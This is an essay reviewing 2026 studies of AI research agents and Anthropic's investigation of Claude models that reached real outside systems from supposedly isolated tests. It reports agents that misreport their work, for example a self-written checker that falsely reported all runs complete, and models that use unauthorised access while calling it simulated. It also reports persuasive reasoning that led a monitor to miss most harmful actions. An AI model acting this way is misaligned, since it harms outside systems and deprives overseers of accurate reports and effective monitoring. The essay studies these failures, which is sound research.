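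The low rate of revision is also partly explained by agents whose first hypothesis was right, since they had nothing to revise. But the agents were often wrong. On the broadest versions of two tasks, identifying ions and identifying molecules from their spectra, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

Better instructions may not help much. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved results on some procedural tasks, but on the harder tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the variation in success that the researchers' statistical model explained, while the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%.

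All three models are now out of date, but *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found related failures in newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Fei and colleagues gave eight agents 100 research tasks each, and experts sorted the failures they saw into 45 patterns. An AI judge then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs. Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning that they don't check what they wrote against what they found, or ask whether their approach was sound. They treat their labels for these failures as less certain than the rest, because such failures are harder to identify than, say, a mismatch between a report and its code.

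They also measured how reliably AI judges find such failures. On 50 runs labelled by experts, a judge that could open an agent's code, logs and data agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, reached 0.53. It missed more because an agent may claim a result that its code never produced, and the report alone doesn't reveal this. A laboratory that screens its agents' reports for anomalies would have the same problem.

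Each task in this study described earlier work and the puzzle it had left open, so the agents didn't have to notice the initial anomaly themselves. They still often failed to compare their answers with their evidence.

### False results slipped into an inquiry

A more direct test is to give an agent a result that should make it suspicious. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into simulated research projects. The agent proposes a line of inquiry and a study, receives the result, and then decides whether to repeat the study, try a new line or draw a conclusion. Cui controls the probability that the result is false. False results sound plausible but contradict what the paper found. The agent counts as having spotted a false result if its next move is to ask to repeat the study.

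Cui also showed models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many answered correctly about half the time, which Cui regards as guessing. They sometimes caught an even smaller share during an inquiry. Cui attributes this to "cognitive tunneling", in which an agent that has to keep track of a long project prioritizes a coherent story over questioning the latest result.

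The evidence for this decline is weaker than it looks. The isolated test, as Cui describes it, contained only false results, so a model that doubted everything would have scored 100%, and 50% need not mean guessing. To measure how well someone distinguishes false results from true ones, one also needs the false-alarm rate. A standard measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of false results flagged, F is the share of true results flagged, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. An agent that flags 50% of false results and 7% of true ones has a d′ of about 1.5. So does an agent that flags 30% and 2%. The second agent catches fewer false results only because it is more reluctant to object.

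Cui's agents were reluctant in this way. They almost never asked to repeat a study after a true result, and asked far more often after a false one. They may therefore still have been able to tell the two apart, but set a higher threshold for requesting a repeat. That could be an advantage for a laboratory with thousands of results to screen.

How much InquiTree reveals about discovery depends on whether spotting a false result takes the same skill as spotting a true surprise. Both contradict what a well-informed reader expects, and the sensible response to either is to check it, as Evans's team did with the insecure-code model. Only the true surprise should hold up when checked, but InquiTree scores only the request to repeat the study. An agent that distrusted everything at odds with the literature would do well on it, but might have dismissed emergent misalignment as a bug.

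Even a vigilant agent could fail when an experiment could reasonably have come out either way, because nobody can tell from the result alone that it is false. Good scientists might do badly on such items as well. Four of the five model families did worse on papers published after their training data ended, so the agents' expectations seem to have come partly from memory, which would not help with a phenomenon that nobody has described.

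*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running research agents in bulk and gives its developers' view of what the agents can't do. The system starts from a topic description of one to three paragraphs and develops many research projects in parallel. In three months it ran thousands of rounds of experiment and audit in more than ten fields, and people wrote none of the code. A critic, working in a fresh context and where possible on a different model, looks for flaws in each idea, experiment and paper before it can advance.

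Sun and colleagues still saw kinds of failure in the deployments that were hard to fix by rewriting prompts. Their slogan is "machines scale, humans steer", and they write that the system does not decide which results matter. This admission deserves some weight because developers have an incentive to make their product look capable, although it comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison. The limit may exist partly because Agon's critics check work against an explicit standard, and an unforeseen finding would not have one.

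### What agents propose when they choose the experiment

An agent that is poor at noticing surprises could still help by choosing experiments that are likely to produce them. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tested this with six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and seven recent papers on language processing. Each model read a paper and its code and proposed five small experiments, first alone and then as a team of several copies. It named a result that would count as success for each experiment, estimated the probability of that result, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were to run.

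Separate agents then attempted all 415 proposals, including those ranked last, so Kanke could compare each ranking with what happened.

Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment was sound and how valuable its result was, and two other AI judges searched the literature to see whether it was new. Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. Kanke identified obvious ideas by having each model list ten follow-ups from the paper alone, and 44% of all proposals matched something on these lists. About two thirds of the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction.

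The agents also tended to have the same ideas, as Anthropic's automated researchers did. For one paper, the four larger models, alone and in teams, all wrote down the same experiment first. Variety came mainly from using different models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, although the Claude models' experiments were sound about as often.

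Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 for a single agent and $24 for a team, or roughly $22 for each of the 73 best, excluding auditing. At these prices, running many experiments is still attractive.

The agents were less good at picking out their best ideas. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But that was only 3 percentage points better (95% confidence interval −8 to 15) than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. In nearly half of cases, the agent's top choice was the experiment it had written first. Agents usually began with obvious ideas. The first experiment they wrote was on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the fifth.

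They also leaned towards experiments that would confirm their predictions. The predicted result occurred for 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices. When other models ranked the same proposals without seeing the results, their top pick was less likely than a random pick to be non-obvious and beyond the paper. A laboratory that let AI judges filter its agents' ideas could therefore lose some of the experiments most likely to produce surprising results. When each experiment costs a few dollars, the laboratory may do better to run them all.

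The agents knew that Kanke would run every experiment, so they may have put little effort into the ranking. Kanke had no human participants, and models produced every label. Two of the three auditors were models under test, and all three saw the outcomes before they judged an experiment's value. Ratings made before an experiment is run also have problems. Kanke cites earlier work in which blind reviewers rated models' ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers had carried out the ideas.

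### Against experts, with a score to aim for

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) bases its scores on experimental results rather than opinion. The model under test acts as a researcher and describes experiments in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Human experts did the same tasks with the same coding agent. The benchmark therefore measures how well a researcher chooses and interprets experiments, separately from programming skill.

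There are eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that models can't train on them. They include selecting training data and making a model withstand adversarial prompts. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. At least two experts attempted each task, 24 in all, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure is the compute multiplier

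M = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

where C is the computing time each needed to reach the score s, and s is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, then M = 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average attempt against the best of about three experts. A run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. The multiplier is the strongest evidence so far that agents can choose experiments as well as people, at least when every experiment returns a score.

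The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. These habits did little harm in a contest for the highest score, but they would do more in a search for anomalies, because an agent that doesn't know the normal variation can't tell an odd result from an ordinary one.

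Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality. An AI judge sorted 540 of the models' solutions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, modified a part or invented one. It found no inventions in these solutions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. It also found none in the experts' solutions, of which 72% combined known parts and only 8% modified one. The tasks evidently didn't require invention, so the lack of inventions is not evidence that models are less inventive than people.

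For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score. The models were told that a hidden score existed, but not how it worked, and they got no feedback from it. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.5, though with so few tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The lower figures also exaggerate the models' disadvantage, because the experts had kept their scores. The models nearly always built their own test. That skill is useful in alignment research, which often lacks good tests, but here the models were still told what kind of improvement to look for.

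### A surprise needs an expectation

A result is surprising only if it differs from what someone expected. Researchers usually don't write down their expectations, but an agent can record a forecast before every experiment with almost no extra effort. A program could then flag the results that the agent had thought unlikely. If the forecasts are good, this would screen for surprises without anyone having to describe them in advance.

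Kanke's study shows how good they are now. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts:

B = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here p_i is the probability the agent gave to its predicted result, and o_i is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, a fifth lower than the 0.240 from forecasting every experiment at the overall success rate of the other papers.

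A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as accurately as the agent that had read the code and searched the literature. The average forecast of six models scored 0.179, better than the agents' own forecasts. A laboratory could therefore get cheap forecasts of each experiment from several outside models, without relying on the agent that designed it.

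Even perfectly calibrated forecasts would produce many flags. If a laboratory runs 10,000 experiments and its forecasters correctly give each expected result a 95% chance, about 500 experiments will still have unexpected results. To cut this to ten, the laboratory would have to flag only results with a forecast probability of one in a thousand or less, and it would need many thousands of past forecasts to check whether probabilities that low were accurate.

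A forecast can also miss simply because of the threshold the agent chose. For one paper, four of Kanke's agents tested the same idea about prediction errors, and the reviewers thought that all four results supported it. Three agents correctly predicted an effect of at least 5 percentage points, but the fourth predicted at least 8 and was wrong. A program that flagged missed forecasts would have picked out the fourth experiment, even though its result agreed with the others.

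A forecast also covers only the quantity being predicted. If Betley's team had forecast how the insecure-code model would rate its own code, that forecast would not have covered what the model said about humans and AIs. To catch such a surprise, an agent would also need to forecast the answers to unrelated questions. Most of those forecasts would be that nothing had changed, which should be easy for a model to predict and which a program can easily check.

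Models are slowly getting better at predicting experimental results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked older and newer models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a crude forecast, which assumes that the next score will equal the last one, and the limit set by random variation between runs. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

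In another test, Claude Opus 5 had to keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. It began to write down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon an idea. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval includes no gain.

### Whole projects

In a real project, an agent has to choose experiments, interpret them and change course for days, often with no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up their answers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote each paper, after months of work on the same question, then graded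 the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first proposed directions were close to the authors' own. But the agents tested their hypotheses on small data sets built by hand or generated artificially. When the hypotheses failed, the agents presented the failures as findings, although the tests were too weak to support those findings. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

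Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems that the study's authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats. Like the auditing agents that missed the answer despite having good evidence, they made poor use of the information they had.

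The rate of discovery may depend more on what an agent does after a hypothesis fails than on how good the hypothesis was. A failed prediction suggests either that the test was bad or that something unexpected is happening. An agent can find out which by running a better test, but these agents rarely did.

Two projects are a small sample. The graders also knew that an agent had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so Claude or its scaffold probably doesn't fully explain them.

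A larger benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gives similar results. Ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, contributed 15 unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. About half the ideas were exploratory, such as finding out where a theory of plasma stops working. Nine agents attempted each idea with no time limit. An AI judge checked whether each of the 135 submissions was honest, complete and up to the scientist's standard, and none met all three criteria.

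Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the honesty check. In 90 the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't. These errors would cause false alarms in a laboratory looking for anomalies, because at these rates a surprising number in an agent's report is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery.

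Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the launch program. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker missed the four and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

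In 34 of the 64, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the standard one with 80% of the data but lost to it with all of the data. A curious researcher might have asked why the advantage disappeared, but the agent made substantial attempts to improve the method, wrote up the shortfall and stopped.

The headline result of zero is partly due to strict marking, because a submission failed if it missed a single condition. The best agent met 84% of the scientists' conditions. A paper with an 84% chance of meeting each of 30 independent conditions would meet them all about once in 190 attempts. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions for scientific success, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on four of its 15 papers.

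### Newer models, human lapses and AI judges

Some of these weaknesses are shrinking from one generation of models to the next. *Into the Unknown* tested several generations on the same problems.

| Model | Submissions that passed the honesty check, out of 15 | Share of the scientists' conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% |
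| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead may be inflated, but that would not explain the improvement among the Claude models. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' main study used Claude Opus 4.8, the weakest model in this table, and might do better with a stronger model.

TasteVal shows even faster progress on one measure, the compute multiplier of the best models, which has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Newer models are mainly getting quicker at reaching a given result. They also run out of ideas later: 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

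There is less evidence that agents are getting better at noticing anomalies. Ríos-García and colleagues found that stronger models stated more hypotheses and gathered more evidence than weaker ones, but connected the two in much the same way. However, the newest models tested in that study and in InquiTree date from September 2025, and nobody has published a repeat of either test with 2026 models.

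A second reply is that people ignore anomalies too. Researchers worked with helpful-only models for some time without noticing that some had malicious tendencies, and the experts in TasteVal invented nothing either. People also disagree about which research is good. *TASTE* reports that experienced safety researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons between proposals before they discussed them. The 77% estimate for humans covers 92 pairs on which the original raters were confident and saw a large difference. With so few pairs, Claude Fable 5's 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be close to guessing or not far behind the researchers. Conference reviewers do little better. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS in which a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

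Human inconsistency makes it harder to say how large the agents' shortfall is, but it doesn't excuse the kinds of error that *Into the Unknown* found most often. Even competent reviewers who disagree about a result's importance should agree on whether an experiment took place.

The third reply is that AI judges may be biased. Models labelled the runs in Ríos-García and colleagues' study, graded every proposal in Kanke's and marked the submissions in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. They may be lenient towards work that resembles their own, or undervalue unusual ideas, as Kanke's rankings suggest. The main results of TasteVal and of Kirgis and colleagues don't depend on AI graders. In one, agents beat experts when each experiment returned a score, while in the other, experts firmly rejected the agents' work when the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The studies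 also used different models and project lengths, so the missing score may not explain the whole difference.

Human baselines are scarcest where they would be most useful for this question. The experts in TasteVal chose experiments to raise a score, and no one has tested researchers on the same simulated inquiries as the agents to see how often they question a false result. People, too, may accept a plausible finding from a trusted colleague without checking it.

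## What AI companies' scanning and research agents have turned up

AI companies keep records of the agents that test their models and do much of their research, which gives them far more material to search than any benchmark contains. Nobody planted a behaviour in most of these records and there is no answer key, so searching them is closer to real discovery than an auditing game is. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic scanned several hundred million such records and had Claude review the ones that looked suspicious.

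### A search through 481 million transcripts

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been isolated. On 30 July, it reported three incidents. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during an exercise that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet.

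Anthropic had relied on an agentic search of the records because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In those transcripts, they found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

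People could not have done this by reading. At half a minute per transcript, one person would need about 2,000 working years to read all 481 million, and 38 years to read just the 9.2 million that reached Claude. Half a minute is also far too short, since each run in the four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. The incidents consisted of only seven runs, so fewer than one in a million of the transcripts that reached Claude contained what the company was looking for. If Claude had wrongly escalated one in a thousand of the rest, people would have had to sort through 9,200 false alarms.

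The first scan missed a whole set of transcripts, and people noticed the gap while doing something else. The screening model leaves out this kind of failure, because it assumes that every experiment is screened and that the only uncertainty is whether the screen recognises an anomaly. A laboratory whose records are spread across many teams and outside partners could easily have other gaps in what a scan covers.

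The second scan makes it less likely that similar incidents remain undetected, but it can't rule them out. Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence, because a scan that misses three in ten incidents would still find all four 24% of the time. The first stage also discarded anything without signs of internet access. If a model in the 481 million transcripts had developed strange opinions about an unrelated subject, the scan would probably have missed it.

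Anthropic started looking after OpenAI had described the fault in its disclosure. By then, the January transcript was about six months old. Anthropic could presumably have searched for signs of internet access earlier, but it had no particular reason to.

### Conditions that no audit had combined

Anthropic audits its models before release, partly with an internal version of Petri, but these audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic explains that it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was simulated and had no intended solution within the permitted scope.

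The behaviour was common under those conditions. The researchers built a similar simulated exercise and ran it 150 times with Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. It took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. A few audits under the right conditions would therefore probably have revealed the problem, while repeating the existing audits thousands of times might not have. In the coverage model, this anomaly is very unlikely to appear in most set-ups and very likely to appear in one.

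These percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The auditing agent was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in practice. The models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that something about the situation was fake.

Agents could help find such combinations before they cause an incident. A list of 100 test conditions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. No team will write that many tests by hand, but an auditing agent could attempt many of them. Someone would still have to put conditions such as "an exercise with no permitted solution" on the list. Anthropic is now adding three conditions to its audits that reflect past incidents: impossible tasks, runs of thousands of turns, and groups of agents.

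Milder signs had appeared earlier. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices, although it had previously called the practice unethical. Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of its training episodes on the grounds that a website was only simulated. The websites were in fact simulated, which made the excuse easy to overlook. Anthropic says that before the incidents it had not been closely tracking biased reasoning, its name for interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action.

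Another sign, a small difference in alignment test results between two versions of Mythos 5, looked like noise. Only one version's training included some early exercises meant to teach the model appropriate limits, for instance by rewarding it for giving up when it could not do a task legitimately. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

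Running the same tests more times might not have settled the question, because the variation was between training runs. To measure it properly, the company would have had to train the model repeatedly, which is very expensive for a model of this size. The researchers got a clearer answer after naming the fault, when they wrote 12 scenarios designed to bring it out and scored the model's reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. A version given a broader set of alignment exercises from midway through training averaged about 2.8.

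The same scenarios showed that biased reasoning had become less common in Anthropic's newest models, a trend nobody had been measuring. As with emergent misalignment, researchers could learn a lot from many runs once they knew what to measure.

### How slower analysis changed the first reading

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models' written reasoning supported this, because in it they regularly called the real internet a simulation, and a model that attacks what it believes is a practice target is mainly making a factual mistake. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. It gave its evidence in a full assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, and conceded there that it should not have made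 such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

Experiments on the transcripts had changed the researchers' minds. They showed each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received from its surroundings, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence that way for only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but something about its situation led it to explain them away.

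The researchers also used resampling, in which they edit a transcript and rerun the model many times from a chosen point, in this case just before it committed to its harmful plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. If the model had been acting on a sincere belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from following its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

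Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company. Resampling helped to distinguish between two possible explanations for its behaviour: that it gave this fact too little weight, or that it assumed it had permission.

| What the researchers added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still engaged the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Further evidence that the company was real | 67% |
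| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A more forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The results fit the second explanation. The model had almost never questioned whether it was authorised, so its written reasoning gave little indication of how much authorisation mattered.

Resampling also showed that an internal research model was much less dependable than its original transcript suggested. In that transcript, the model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of cases, though it might have stopped later in others.

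Asking Mythos 5 direct questions partway through the transcript produced mixed evidence. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in up to 88% of answers around the time it chose its plan, and in far fewer later. It also admitted possible harm more often when the question said the answer would stay private (27% of the time instead of 13%). But Anthropic found that the wording of a question affected the answer.

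Interpretability contributed the least certain evidence. One tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output suggested the surroundings were real. But such tools can make things up, and a description like "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text the model was writing. The researchers call this evidence inconclusive on its own.

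In this investigation, running many experiments helped people interpret an anomaly they had already found, a use that the screening model leaves out. People could not have chosen between the rival explanations of the transcripts by reading them more carefully, and the replays were easy to automate. Language models graded most of the results, more than people could check by hand. People chose which explanations to test and decided what the results meant. They sometimes disagreed, for example about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

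The Mythos 5 transcript also misled an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the transcript, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the system flagged about 50%. The company's first human reading had relied on the same reasoning and reached a similarly mild conclusion. When an AI reviewer and a human reviewer agree because both trust the same misleading account, their agreement adds little assurance. The monitor did flag the other two incidents the researchers tested, so the problem may be limited to models whose reasoning is persuasive.

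Anthropic concludes that the behaviour was more severe than anything it had previously reported, but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no sign that agents worked together, pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to avoid oversight. The investigation may still count as an alignment discovery, since Anthropic says it changed the company's view of how serious the consequences of such misalignment can be. The researchers could not identify a root cause in training.

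Anthropic is also judging its own models, and it has already changed its account once. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check the analysis. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to further transcripts and to employees. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it.

### What the automation figures measure

Companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the earlier figure at 1% in March.

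The figure comes from a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its upper levels are as follows:

- AL3: AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, or "leads": AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works fully autonomously, which includes identifying the problem, deciding what work it requires, testing a solution and putting it into use.

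Anthropic applied the scale to internal records such as Slack messages and placed more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above, with none at AL5. A task at AL4 begins with a prompt, so someone has usually decided what to look into. The index could therefore reach 100% at AL4 while people still chose every question. It also doesn't measure whether the work led to a surprise. An agent that completes a routine parameter sweep and one that comes across something like emergent misalignment could both count as leading their tasks.

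Most of this work isn't alignment research, either. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. The Business Times reports that the company considers these figures conservative, because when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

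Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude matches skilled people at running experiments that someone has specified, but lags behind them in choosing goals. It adds that models could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in one benchmark in 2024 and solved nearly all of it fifteen months later. Reproducing results helps rule out error, but in such a benchmark the right answer is known in advance.

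Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI published its own account in early September. OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still direct the work and set research priorities. Like Anthropic's index, this milestone describes how much work agents can do by the company's own definition, and neither company presents its measure as a count of alignment discoveries.

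In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey about model use to support a claim about automated research. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording and level of detail of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. An index based on work records avoids some of these problems, though the company still decides how to classify each piece of work.

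Research output may also grow less than output in one part of the job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in an analysis for METR that starts from this figure, points out that coding is only part of a researcher's work. If each line of code is worth as much as before, all the economic models in the analysis imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

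A simple formula shows what a speed-up of this kind could mean for discoveries. If a share c of the time needed for a discovery goes into work that agents make k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − c) + c/k]

Suppose, as an invented example, that writing and running experiments takes half the time, and noticing, checking and interpreting results takes the other half. If agents do the first half eight times as fast, discoveries come 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the rate would only double. Agents could increase the rate further if they also helped with interpretation, as they did in the resampling experiments.

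Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of the tasks that make up AI research. A company could use it to see where time goes by sorting its records of AI use into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". If agents were taking over the second task as quickly as the first, that would be better evidence about discovery than a single overall percentage, though it wouldn't show whether the agents chose good experiments.

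### Why discoveries are hard to count

In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Mint reports that one monitoring system at the company flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, chosen by automated review. The system is designed to catch threats, so a strange but harmless result would have little chance of being among the 50.

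A count of flagged transcripts is a poor measure of discovery, because it rises whenever a company runs more agents or makes its monitor more sensitive. It can also fall because a model's reasoning has become better at persuading the monitor. Counting only confirmed cases doesn't fully solve the problem, because it isn't clear what counts as a case. Anthropic's investigation of the summer's incidents involved 9.2 million flagged transcripts, seven runs, four incidents, two forms of misalignment and, in the company's judgment, no new kind of misalignment.

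The number of papers is also a poor measure of discoveries. One discovery can lead to many papers, as emergent misalignment did, and a paper that reports a higher benchmark score may contain no discovery. Agents have made papers easier to produce. Most of the agent-written papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark failed its honesty check, so growth in the number of papers could partly reflect more errors.

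Published reports of odd behaviour may eventually provide a better record. In September, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released the first six. Anthropic is setting up a similar process, with stated criteria for what it will report and when. But the number of reports will depend on each company's criteria and how hard it looks. Companies also have more reason to report behaviour that could harm someone than behaviour that is merely puzzling.

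A useful count of discoveries would need a fixed definition of a discovery, and judges who don't know whether a person or an agent made the finding. The judges could rate how surprising a result is before they learn whether it is real, much as Evans's team did in its small survey. They would also have to wait, because it can take a year or more to find out whether a result holds up and whether anyone builds on it. The record for each discovery should include how it was found, how many experiments the laboratory had run and how many hours people had spent checking results. Without those figures, nobody could tell whether a change in the count came from extra experiments or extra staff.

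Even a careful count would take years to show a change, because major discoveries are rare. Suppose judges counted four in one year and eight in the next. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and discoveries arrived independently, eight or more of the 12 would still fall in the second year 19% of the time. The count would have to rise from four to about 12 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and by then the models, the methods and the number of researchers would probably have changed too.
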